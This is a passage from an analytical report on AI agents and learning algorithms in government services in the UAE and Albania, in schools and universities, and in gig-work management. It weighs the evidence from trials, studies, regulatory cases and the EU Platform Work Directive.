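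The best-known service in the plan, a personal assistant called Mira, will open in stages from March 2027. People will describe what they need in their own words, and Mira will find the right service, check the data, coordinate the departments involved and follow the request until it is complete. The first services include renewing passports, identity cards and family members' residence permits, issuing documents for newborns and booking medical appointments. Mira will pay fees only after the user agrees.

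### What is running there

The UAE's federal government launched its first four AI agents in May 2026. According to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026), one supports procurement teams, one helps to verify and review data in tax audits, one finds information for staff who answer customers, and one helps technical teams with IT problems. All four assist officials, and none is described as having the power to award a contract or assess a tax.

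In September the Cabinet also approved an advisory system of 32 specialised AI advisers, which analyse policies and laws, assess their effects and make recommendations to ministers, as reported in WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages* (2026). That month, five months into the wider two-year programme, a ministerial council reviewed its first phase. Novinata.bg's *ОАЕ разширяват използването на Agentic AI в държавното управление*, a Bulgarian report based on WAM's, says that this phase consisted of training staff, assessing services and choosing priorities, and that some of the projects ministries had proposed would go into operation in the next phase.

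More autonomous services are running in the individual emirates, which have their own governments. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) surveyed them in October and reported that some already complete transactions while others are still in development. These services show what the technology can do, but they are weak evidence of progress towards the federal target.

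Abu Dhabi, for example, uses AutoGov, a feature of its service platform, TAMM, to renew certain licences and medical appointments automatically. When the emirate unveiled it, Lacsina (2025) reported in *Abu Dhabi unveils world’s first AI-powered public servant at GITEX Global 2025* that users would choose how much to automate for each recurring service. AutoGov can therefore start a renewal without a new request, within limits the user has set. Renewing a licence on time does not require the software to have any discretion over whether the person qualifies for it.

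In July the emirate of Ajman completed what it called the UAE's first renewal of a trade licence by an AI agent. The system notifies the business before the licence expires and, if the lease on the premises has run out, guides the customer through renewing the lease first. According to Gulf News' *Ajman launches UAE's first Agentic AI service to renew trade licences*, it also requests approval during the process. OneClick, a separate assistant in Ajman's free zones, guides an investor from a business idea through identity and compliance checks to an instant licence. Of the services that WAM describes, OneClick comes closest to a decision by AI, though WAM does not make clear whether the software applies fixed criteria or uses judgement, or whether an official approves the result.

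The headline figures need careful reading. Abu Dhabi processes 95 per cent of requests on TAMM "using AI", a phrase that covers anything from sorting a message to completing a case. Dubai's electricity and water authority said it had turned 16 of its 21 services into "AI-enhanced, autonomous" ones in under 90 days. Thirteen of the 16 are supported by a framework for reconciling payments, which means matching incoming money to the bills it settles. This is useful work, but it involves little discretion over anyone's rights. The figures also come from the bodies that run the services, and WAM cites no independent check.

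In these announcements, "autonomous" usually means that the software completes a series of steps without staff. Whether AI assists or decides depends instead on who can turn down an application, and on what grounds. An agent may have no choice about the outcome even if it completes every step, while staff who press every button may simply be following the software's advice.

### Albania's AI minister

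Diella began in 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal, where it helped people obtain official documents. In September that year Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that it would join his cabinet and would manage and award all public tenders. He promised that tenders would be "100 per cent" free of corruption. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* noted at the time that the government did not explain how people would oversee the system or how it would resist manipulation.

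The promise addressed corruption in public contracts, which have long been a source of scandal in Albania. The European Union wants to see progress against corruption before it admits the country. Rama calls Albania a nation of cousins, in which almost everyone knows someone, and argues that technology has no friends and does not fear reprisals. But even if the software favours no one, the people who write the tender criteria, supply the data or maintain the system could still do so.

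Rama later described a much smaller role for Diella than awarding every tender. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, a Romanian report that draws on the Spanish newspaper El País, quotes him as saying that the government does not delegate final decisions to Diella, and that its job is to process data and provide answers quickly.

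A year after the appointment, even the smaller role was incomplete. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, says that the procurement function was still in development and the government had not named anyone legally responsible for it. So far Diella has served mostly as a portal assistant. In November 2026 the government claimed more than 3 million interactions and more than 160,000 documents for it, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). These figures measure use of the portal and don't show whether tenders have become more honest.

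The next stage is a centralised procurement system, which Rama presented that month. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that the system will use AI to analyse risk and prepare documents, and that Diella will manage a virtual file on each business so that firms no longer have to gather papers for every bid. According to Kokonozi's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026), a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will soon join Diella.

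Diella still has the title of minister, but its legal position and its use of an actress's face and voice are in dispute. EFE's anniversary report mentions a case before the Constitutional Court. Anila Bisha, the actress who supplied the avatar's face and voice, is also suing the government. Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»* reports her claim that she agreed to their use only on e-Albania, under a contract that ended on 31 December 2025. A government spokeswoman called the claim nonsense but welcomed the chance to settle it in court. In March 2026, ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* reported that a Tirana court had refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the main case go ahead. Bisha is asking for 1 million euros. Her case concerns her image, so if she wins, the government might be able to keep the software and change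 the face.

A criminal investigation is more damaging to the original promise. Prosecutors suspect the heads of AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group. They also allege that the group had a technology entrepreneur abducted to make him withdraw complaints about more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, an account of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, adds that no court has convicted the people involved and that Diella's development is not among the suspect tenders. The affair undermines the idea that a country can take people out of procurement by handing it to software, because people still have to run the software, but it does not show that anyone has corrupted Diella.

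If Diella had received the role Rama first announced, it might have come close to an autonomous social machine. A public tender, like an auction, is already a social machine. Software that ranked bids by a fixed formula would only automate the clerk's part. If the software also learned which kinds of bidder later delivered good work, and changed the formula to get better results, bidders would adapt to the new formula and their next bids would change it again. The planned files and risk analysis could supply some of the data for such a loop, though the government has not said it intends to build one.

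### When an agent becomes part of a social machine

An AI agent that processes applications becomes part of a social machine when it learns from citizens' behaviour and adjusts how it treats them. Suppose an agent renews trade licences. At first it reminds every business 30 days before the licence expires, checks the documents and issues the renewal. However advanced the AI it uses to read the documents, it is not yet part of a social machine, because what one applicant does has no effect on how it treats the next.

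Suppose the city now lets the agent experiment with the timing. It reminds 1,000 businesses 30 days ahead and another 1,000 only 10 days ahead. In the first group, 700 renew on time, compared with 800 in the second, so the agent switches everyone to 10 days and later compares 10 days with 5. The businesses' responses are now a working part of the system. The agent chooses its actions to increase on-time renewals, and no business controls it. Although it controls only the date of a message, it passes all three tests.

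The same kind of learning matters much more if the city uses it to decide which applicants to scrutinize. The agent might find that applications from small restaurants often contain errors, and start asking restaurants for extra documents. Some owners would hire a consultant who knows what gets through, some would describe the business as a shop, and some would give up. Each response would change the records the agent uses to set its next requirements. Predictive policing can work similarly when patrols produce the crime records that direct later patrols.

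Some systems fall between fixed and continuously learning. The model that Amsterdam built to flag welfare applications for investigation, for example, learned from past cases once and then stayed the same. Present applicants affect such a model only if someone retrains it. Staff who retrain it every year and examine what has changed are choosing the new rule. But if they approve each update without examining it, the system in practice determines the rule, and the feedback loop is the same as in a continuously learning system, but slower.

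The Emirati plans could fall on either side of this line. Lacsina reported that when AutoGov was unveiled, the head of TAMM spoke of "intelligent journeys that adapt to each person's needs". If a user has chosen automatic renewal, the service is adapting to that user's instruction. If it changes what it offers one person because of how thousands of others responded, it works like a recommender. Taken literally, the prime minister's promise of improvements in real time would mean the second kind of adaptation. The procedure the federal government set up in October is more cautious, since a laboratory tests services with customers and assesses them before launch.

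A system that fails the tests can still do great harm, as Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits affair did without a machine that learned continuously from the people accused. When an agent refuses valid claims under a fixed rule, the public body needs to correct the rule and provide a working appeal. A learning system requires the same safeguards, and someone also has to monitor how its rules and people's behaviour change each other over time. A public body can find out which kind it has by asking the supplier whether one applicant's conduct can alter how the next is treated. It should ask again after each major update, because an update could add that kind of learning without changing what users see.

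## What would it do in schools and universities?

Some learning platforms come closer to an autonomous social machine than most government systems now in use. They estimate what a pupil likes or knows, choose the next item accordingly, and use one pupil's responses to decide what to show another. A school that adopts such a platform lets it make choices that a teacher or a textbook author used to make.

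### How a learning platform works

Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech*, describe one such platform in detail. Freadom is a reading app for Indian children aged 3 to 12 who are learning English, and it consists mainly of short illustrated stories. Until 2021 its editors, or simple rules, chose the same stories for every child in a grade. The personalised version works as follows:

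1. The app shows a child a row of 15 stories, which she can open, start, finish or skip.
2. It turns each response into a number: 1 for finishing a story, 0.5 for starting it, 0.3 for only opening its description, and 0 for passing it over in favour of another.
3. From all the children's numbers, the software estimates each child's tastes and each story's characteristics, and predicts how far each child would get with each story.
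4. Once a week it ranks the stories for each child and puts the top 15 in her row. During the week it replaces any story she has started. If she uses the section on two days without finishing any of the top three, it drops those as well.

The third step is what connects the children to one another. In simplified form, the prediction is

predicted engagement = σ(taste × characteristic + general terms),

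where the general terms stand for how active the child is and how popular the story is, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The real model uses several characteristics, which the software infers without naming them. An invented example with one characteristic, and with the general terms set to zero, is enough to show the effect.

Suppose a girl's taste for animal stories is 2. The software has little data yet on a story about a goat, and puts its animal characteristic at 0.1. Her predicted engagement is σ(0.2), or 0.55. Other children who like animal stories then finish the goat story, and the software raises its estimate to 1. Her predicted engagement rises to σ(2), or 0.88, and the story moves up her row although she has done nothing in the meantime.

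Freadom's personalised section passes all three tests for an autonomous social machine. The data comes from the children's reading, the software selects stories to increase engagement, and no child can control what the others see. The company's staff and publishers still decide which stories the app contains.

A platform can also estimate a student's skill. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, built one to teach Python programming to high-school students in Taipei. It chooses the difficulty of each practice problem from four levels. It estimates how well the student performs at the start of a module, the best performance the student could reach, and how much the student improves with each problem.

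An older method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, records only whether each answer is right or wrong, and classes a skill as either learned or not. Beginners rarely get a program right the first time, often because of a typo, so this method would never class their skills as learned. Chung and colleagues instead use a language model to examine the student's edits and conversations with the platform's chatbot. Adding a missing check to a program counts as a serious attempt, but tidying its spacing does not. Asking what a line of code means counts for more than asking for the answer.

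The software keeps a set of possible profiles of the student and gives more weight to those that fit what the student does. To choose a problem, it simulates many possible sequences of problems, finds the one that leads to the highest performance, and sets its first problem. Once the student has worked on that problem, the software updates the profiles and plans again.

Students influence one another more slowly here than on Freadom. The software based its starting estimates of students in 2025 on data from students in a 2024 pilot, then adjusted each estimate using the student's own work. If a school retrained such a system every year, each class would affect the exercises that the next class received.

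### Engagement and learning

Agrawal and colleagues tested Freadom's recommendations for two weeks in July and August 2021. They randomly divided 7,750 users between the personalised section and the editors' choices. All had already interacted with at least 60 stories, because the software needs a history to work from. The results cover only the 3,023 users who opened the app during the trial.

Engagement with the personalised section was about 60 per cent higher than with the editors' version. Children with unusual tastes gained most, which makes sense because editors choose stories for a typical child. Engagement across the whole app rose by about 14 per cent, so the children were not just switching from other sections. The app-wide figure is less certain, because its standard error is 7 points and the true effect could be close to zero. The children also read little. Over the two weeks,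 the average child finished 1.89 stories in the control group and 2.25 in the personalised group.

The trial did not measure learning, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge. The company assumed that children who read more on the app would learn more. This is plausible for a child with few English books at home, but less so if the extra time on the app replaced other study. After the trial, the company still used the evidence about engagement to justify introducing the personalised section for all eligible users.

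The two goals separate when the item a pupil is most likely to finish is not the one that teaches most. Suppose a platform can set one of three problems:

| Problem | Chance that the pupil finishes it | Learning if finished | Expected learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 1 | 0.95 |
| Medium | 70% | 3 | 2.10 |
| Hard | 30% | 5 | 1.50 |

A platform that maximises finished problems sets the easy problem, while one that maximises learning sets the medium one. The first platform's records look excellent because the pupil finishes almost everything. Maximising learning is harder because it requires the figures in the third column, which nobody can observe directly. The platform has to infer them from how the pupil does later.

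The Taipei trial shows that a platform can increase both effort and learning. Chung and colleagues randomly assigned students at ten high schools to either the adaptive sequence or a fixed one that went from easy to hard within each module. Both groups had the same course material and chatbot. After about five months, they took a written exam in person, without digital devices, and external graders marked it. The results cover 770 of the 1,047 participants. Chung and colleagues excluded students who dropped out, students flagged for cheating and some whose programme was not comparable.

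Students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Chung and colleagues say this equals six to nine months of schooling by some estimates. That conversion depends on how much students in other subjects and countries typically learn in a year, so the percentile is more reliable. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

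Both groups completed nearly the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent more time on them and made more attempts. In the statistical analysis, this extra effort accounts for almost all of the exam gain. That link is less certain than the exam result because Chung and colleagues could randomly assign the problem sequence but not the effort. Still, the software chose problems to raise expected performance, and effort rose too. A platform that chose problems only to keep students busy might get them to work just as long but learn less.

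### Practice scores and exam scores

A pupil can do well on a platform while learning less. The best-known example is a study that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* describes how they divided nearly 1,000 high-school maths students in Turkey into three groups. One group practised with GPT Base, a chat assistant similar to the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. Another used GPT Tutor, which included teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook. Both assistants ran on GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and is now several generations old.

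PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that in practice sessions, students with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor 127 per cent higher. All the students then took an exam without assistance. The GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower than the control group, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the control group.

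This is a serious problem for any platform that learns from practice scores. If such a platform had compared GPT Base with the textbook, it would have switched everyone to GPT Base. Exam results would have fallen, while the platform's own data would have shown only an improvement. The result for GPT Tutor is more encouraging, but a very large gain in practice still produced no measurable gain in the exam.

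A newer model may not remove the problem, because a model that gives better explanations is also better at doing the pupil's work. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between studies that used different model versions. It suggests that coursework may rarely have needed the extra ability of GPT-4 over its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Both models are now old, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

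Records from ordinary use raise a similar concern. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyses millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. By comparing work under different levels of supervision and problems more or less susceptible to AI, it links generative AI to less study time on maths problems and less of the knowledge that those problems build. Nobody assigned these students to use or avoid AI, so the evidence is less direct than that from Bastani's experiment, but it covers far more work over a much longer period.

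Outside help also distorts an adaptive platform's estimate of a pupil's skill. If a pupil copies a correct answer from a chatbot, software that tracks only right and wrong answers will count it as evidence of skill and may set something harder, which gives the pupil more reason to copy again. Chung and colleagues made copying less convenient by disabling copy and paste on their platform, but a student with a phone can still type out an answer.

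Unrestricted chatbots do not always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They let a randomly chosen group use AI, with ChatGPT running GPT-4o ready on the screen, and forbade the rest from using it. On tests that all the students took without AI, those who had been allowed to use it for the essay scored 0.28 standard deviations higher immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later.

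The time limit may explain part of the difference from the Turkish result. Both groups in the American experiment studied for about the same time, but those with access to AI reported spending less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. A pupil who uses a chatbot to finish a set of maths problems early may stop studying.

How students used the chatbot also seems to matter. Contractor and Reyes classified 61 per cent of the AI users as working with it, mainly by asking for explanations, 9 per cent as having it do the work, and 27 per cent as doing both. Those who had it do the work submitted better essays in the first session, but not when they wrote unaided a week later. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the group contained only a handful of people, who chose how to use the tool.

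### Lessons with a teacher or tutor in charge

Two trials of Google's models kept a person closely involved, and both had positive results. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils in British secondary schools who used Eedi, an online maths platform. When a pupil started a tutoring session, the platform randomly assigned either a human tutor or LearnLM, Google's AI tutor. A human tutor reviewed each message that LearnLM drafted. Pupils with the supervised AI were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve a new problem correctly than pupils with a human tutor alone. The trial did not test LearnLM without a supervisor, so it does not show how well the AI would work in a school that used it alone.

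The other trial took place in Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce and the government sees technology as one way to support pupils and teachers. With the education ministry's authorisation, Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) tested the Gemini assistant's Guided Learning feature in 12 government-supported schools. The trial enrolled 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes. It randomly assigned half the classes to use Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks in late 2025. The teacher introduced each lesson, pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. The pupils used Gemini 2.5 Pro at first and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks.

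Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher in maths than those in the other classes, which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true gain could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Google makes Gemini and helped run the trial, but an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used it. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, gives a final sample of 1,637 pupils and records no link between dropping out and a pupil's group.

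Pupils who were already good at maths benefited more. The gain grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation by which a pupil started ahead, so a pupil who started one standard deviation below average would have gained about 0.06. In Taipei, the gains went to beginners, so neither trial supports a general claim that AI tutoring narrows or widens gaps. Google and Fab AI suspect that motivation, reading and familiarity with computers held the weaker pupils back, and they want to design future lessons around those problems.

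The control teachers received the same training but taught ordinary lessons, so the trial measured the combined effect of devices, pair work, class discussion and AI. It covered one district for eight weeks, so it cannot show what a national programme would achieve over several years. Neither report describes software that learned from one pupil how to treat another. They are good evidence that AI can help in a lesson run by a person, but do not test an autonomous social machine.

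### Predicting who will drop out

Schools also use pupils' data to decide whom to help. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction ran a system from 2012 to 2023 that estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It used more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, family income and race. Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023) reports that twice a year schools received a list that marked each pupil green for low risk, yellow for moderate risk or red for high risk. Staff decided what to do with the list, so this was not an autonomous social machine.

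*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated it with nearly a decade of data on more than 200,000 students. The predictions sorted pupils well. About 97 per cent of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 70 per cent of the high-risk group, so most pupils with a red label still graduated on time.

Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped pupils by comparing those just above the cut-off for a higher-risk category with those just below it. The two groups had almost the same scores, so a large difference in graduation would probably come from the label and the help that followed. The researchers estimate that a higher-risk label increased the chance of graduating on time by 5 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −2 to 12 per cent, so the system may have helped or had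 no effect.

One possible reason is the lack of guidance on how to help the pupils who were labelled. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* says that schools had no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received. The department did offer training and recommended that schools look at high-risk pupils first. But without a record of the help, the state could not learn which kinds worked, however accurate its predictions were. A randomised trial by the US Department of Education in 73 schools across three Midwestern states, which Perdomo and colleagues summarise, had a similarly modest result. After a year, the schools with early warning systems had slightly less chronic absence but no improvement in suspensions or low grades.

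Perdomo and colleagues also question whether the state needed individual scores. Wisconsin's school districts are so segregated by income and race that facts about a pupil's school and district predict dropping out almost as well as a full file on the pupil. Five schools account for 10 per cent of the state's dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues calculate that directing help to pupils in high-risk schools and districts would have raised graduation at least as much as using individual scores, while requiring less data and without labelling children. The calculation assumes that the help works equally well for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. They warn against applying the conclusion to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

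Perdomo and colleagues found that, among pupils in the same school environment, the available facts about individuals, including their test scores, were only weakly related to graduation. A counsellor with time for only ten pupils might still want a ranked list of names, but the counsellor's own knowledge of the pupils could easily be more useful. The case for school-level data is stronger still for a state deciding where to spend money. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that school-level data offers "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

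Labels can themselves harm pupils. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), Kennise Perry, a former Milwaukee pupil who thinks her schools probably considered her high risk, said of such labels, "you're not even giving them a chance". She worries that teachers will expect less of a pupil with a red label. The study of the cut-off found no sign that the labels reduced graduation on average, though it could not rule out a small harm. Perdomo and colleagues found the predictions more accurate for non-White pupils than for White pupils, but the differences in performance could still lead the system to give White pupils priority over non-White pupils at equal risk.

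### When universities are the ones scored

Scores can reorganise institutions as well as guide pupils. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied this in a 2007 paper on American law schools. Publishers had introduced rankings to inform the public and hold universities to account. Over time, universities and applicants came to treat a high rank as prestige in itself, and so worth pursuing for its own sake.

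A ranking whose publisher keeps the formula fixed is a social machine but not an autonomous one. The universities in it still adapt to it. Espeland and Sauder found that universities changed how they selected students, spent money and organised work. Some hired staff to manage their ranking, and some manipulated internal rules to improve their figures.

Suppose a formula rewards a university for the average test score of its new students. The university can try to attract better applicants by improving its teaching, but this may take years. It can more reliably raise the average at the next admission round by moving scholarship money from poorer applicants to those with high scores. This changes who studies there without improving the teaching. If rival universities do the same, they may all spend more on high scorers and end up with the same ranks as before.

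Espeland and Sauder call the underlying process commensuration, which means turning different qualities into quantities on one scale. This makes comparison easier, and an applicant who knows nothing about a university may learn something useful from its rank. But it also draws attention to the qualities in the formula and away from the rest. If a school judged its teachers by a learning platform's dashboard, the teachers would likewise have a reason to assign more of whatever raised the figures. The platform would then learn from a classroom that teachers had reorganised around the platform's own score.

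### Who should decide to adopt it?

Cristianini and Scantamburlo are concerned about systems that people cannot decline, including in schools, where pupils usually can't leave a platform that is part of the lessons. They argue that running a school's activities through such a platform is a policy decision as well as a technical one. The decision rests on the assumptions that every family has a suitable device and that everyone agrees with the educational values behind the platform's functions. They want individuals, families and the board of teachers to discuss these assumptions and take part in the decision.

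The values can be hard to see because they are in the settings. A platform that rewards speed treats quick answers as a sign of understanding. One that always sets the problem with the highest expected gain in test scores leaves out a book that a child might enjoy but no exam covers. The Freadom team had to decide that opening a story's description was worth 0.3 of finishing the story. That is a small judgement about what counts as reading, and a parent or teacher could reasonably have chosen another number.

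Schools already choose textbooks without asking every family, but teachers and parents can read a textbook before the term begins, and every pupil in the class gets the same one. With an adaptive platform, they approve a method of choosing material, and the choices change as pupils respond, which is one reason to demand more of the software. Families have no direct say in those choices, as they do when they list their preferred schools for a place-assignment algorithm. The difference from textbooks is smaller if people check the material in advance. In Taipei, teaching assistants reviewed every AI-generated problem before it entered the collection, so the software controlled the order and difficulty but could only give students problems that someone had read.

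South Korea tried to introduce AI textbooks nationally before it had secured this kind of agreement. The books were meant to adapt lessons and exercises to each pupil, and the government originally planned to make them compulsory. After teachers and parents objected, the government let schools decide whether to use them when they arrived in March 2025, initially for mathematics, English and computing in certain grades. In August 2025 the National Assembly removed their legal status as textbooks and reclassified them as supplementary material, which schools could still use. The vote was not a measure of how well the books taught.

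## What does its use as a manager show?

Ride-hailing and delivery apps have managed workers through autonomous social machines for more than a decade, the longest record such systems have in any institutional role. In this practice, usually called algorithmic management, software assigns work, monitors it, sets pay and disciplines workers. About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to *EU* (2026), a statement by the campaign group Human Rights Watch. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), two of the group's staff, write in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that the practice has spread from rides and food delivery to cleaning, translation, and health and care work.

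### From a job offer to a suspension

When a passenger requests a car, the software chooses a driver and offers the job, and the driver accepts or declines. During the trip, the driver's phone reports the route and driving style. Afterwards the passenger rates the driver. The software adds all this to the driver's record, along with any jobs the driver has declined or cancelled. That record can affect later rewards and penalties, up to suspension.

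Each step replaces something that a middle manager would do at a conventional taxi or courier firm.

| Step | What the software does | The manager's task it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Job offer | Picks a driver for each request | Allocating work |
| Location and driving data | Follows the trip through the phone | Supervising |
| Passenger ratings | Averages the stars | Appraising staff and hearing complaints |
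| Acceptance and cancellation rates | Counts jobs refused or dropped | Checking reliability |
| Pay offer | Sets a price or bonus for a trip, time or place | Agreeing pay and finding people for busy shifts |
| Suspension | Closes the account for a time or for good | Disciplining and dismissing |

Passengers appraise drivers by rating them, without pay and mostly without thinking of it as appraisal. A human manager who hears that a driver was late can ask why, but a two-star rating looks the same in the record whether the driver was rude or the road was closed.

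The whole system passes the three tests for an autonomous social machine. It cannot work without the actions of drivers and passengers. The software selects offers and prices, probably to increase completed trips or revenue. No driver controls the system, although a group of drivers who logged off together might briefly raise the pay offered.

Suspension is a partial exception. According to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), Uber's systems deactivated drivers whose ratings fell below a threshold. The ratings come from a social machine, but a fixed threshold is ordinary automation, so the step that harms drivers most may be the simplest software in the system.

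Warehouse software can monitor workers just as closely with less autonomy. Amazon constantly measures its warehouse workers against performance standards. If managers set the standard and the software only measures who meets it, the system fails the second test. It would pass if the software itself raised the required speed whenever most workers reached it.

### What workers and passengers gain

Software that considers several ride requests together can reduce total waiting time compared with a dispatcher who handles one call at a time. Suppose driver A is 2 minutes from Maria and 3 minutes from Tom, while driver B is 4 minutes from Maria and 12 from Tom. Maria books just before Tom. A dispatcher who sends the nearest car gives her driver A, and Tom waits 12 minutes for driver B, a total of 14 minutes. The software sends driver B to Maria and driver A to Tom, so she waits 4 minutes and he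 waits 3, a total of 7. Maria waits twice as long as she would have with the dispatcher, and she will probably never know that a closer car was available.

Workers can also start easily and choose when to log on. Around 55,000 people in Estonia do platform work in a given week, and about 70 per cent do it on top of a salaried job, according to the researcher Kaire Holts in ERR News' *How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?* A fixed rota would be of little use to someone who wants a few extra hours after a shift elsewhere.

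People with flexible hours may still work long ones. Nearly 14,000 people in Estonia work at least 50 hours a week on platforms, about a quarter of those who do platform work each week. Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing and delivery company, told ERR News that it sends reminders to people who have worked too long but in some cases can't force them off the app. Holts found that workers believed they had a great deal of autonomy, but she also saw signs of overwork.

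### Pay and unpaid waiting

Fast matching depends on having drivers free nearby, and drivers usually wait without pay. Suppose passengers in one district need seven hours of driving every hour, and drivers earn 15 euros for each hour spent on a job. With ten drivers logged on, each is busy 70 per cent of the time and earns 10.50 euros an hour. If four more log on, each is busy half the time and earns 7.50 euros. Passengers get their cars sooner and the platform sells at least as many trips, but the drivers bear the cost of the extra waiting. A firm that paid its drivers by the hour would bear that cost itself, so it would have a reason to send some of them home.

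Workers in several countries told Human Rights Watch that their idle time ranged between those two levels, 30 and 50 per cent. The group also cites a survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, which French public research institutes and the medical charity Médecins du Monde published in March 2026. The couriers worked an average of 63 hours a week and earned less than 4 euros an hour after expenses. Simet and Bacciarelli put that at about a third of the minimum wage. In Germany, the Fairwork project assessed seven large platforms and found only one that could show its workers earned the minimum wage after expenses.

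These figures are strong evidence that many couriers earn very little, but weaker evidence that algorithms are the reason. Most French delivery platforms treat couriers as self-employed, so the minimum wage does not protect them, and they could earn just as little under a human dispatcher who paid by the delivery. The software's effect is clearer in the pressure to accept work. Drivers could legally decline a job, but doing so lowered their acceptance rate. Drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch researchers that they took rides they considered unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings and endanger their accounts.

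### Suspension and error

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber about 825 million euros under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026) traces the case to complaints from 171 drivers in France. The authority concluded that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software deactivated accounts without meaningful human involvement, and that Uber did not tell drivers enough about this process. Some drivers lost access because the software flagged possible fraud, for example after a detour that seemed to inflate the fare.

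Uber disputes the most serious finding. According to *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate, since it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number is small, but it covers a single year and excludes temporary suspensions for suspected fraud. Uber has appealed, so the courts may reduce or overturn the fine. The authority says Uber has since changed its practices.

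The decision shows more about procedure than about accuracy, because a computer can dismiss someone unlawfully and still be right about the facts. Simet and Bacciarelli report a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas that gives some idea of how often the facts were wrong. Nearly a third of the workers said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and the companies later cleared nearly half of those. On these figures, up to one in six of the workers surveyed had lost access despite doing nothing wrong. The survey relies on what workers said, and they can't always tell whether software or a person closed their account. It may also miss errors, since some innocent workers probably never won an appeal.

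Even accurate fraud-detection software can suspend more innocent drivers than cheats. Suppose 100 of 10,000 drivers cheat, and a detector catches 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 9,900 honest drivers, which is 99 people. More than half of the 189 drivers it suspends are innocent, because honest drivers greatly outnumber cheats.

An older Italian case involved a milder penalty than suspension. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully penalised riders by reducing their access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. The system recorded absences but disregarded the reasons, so it could reduce strikers' access to shifts without identifying them as strikers, whereas a human manager who cut strikers' shifts would have known what the decision meant.

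### What European law now requires

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive covers employment status and algorithmic management.

The law presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that what happens in practice, including any automated monitoring, counts for more than what the contract says. National law still defines direction and control, so a courier using the same app could be an employee in one country and self-employed in another.

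The rules on algorithmic management include the following:

- **Monitoring.** Platforms may not process data on workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations, or collect data while they are off duty. They also may not try to predict who will join a union.
- **Explanation.** They must tell workers how automated systems monitor and evaluate them.
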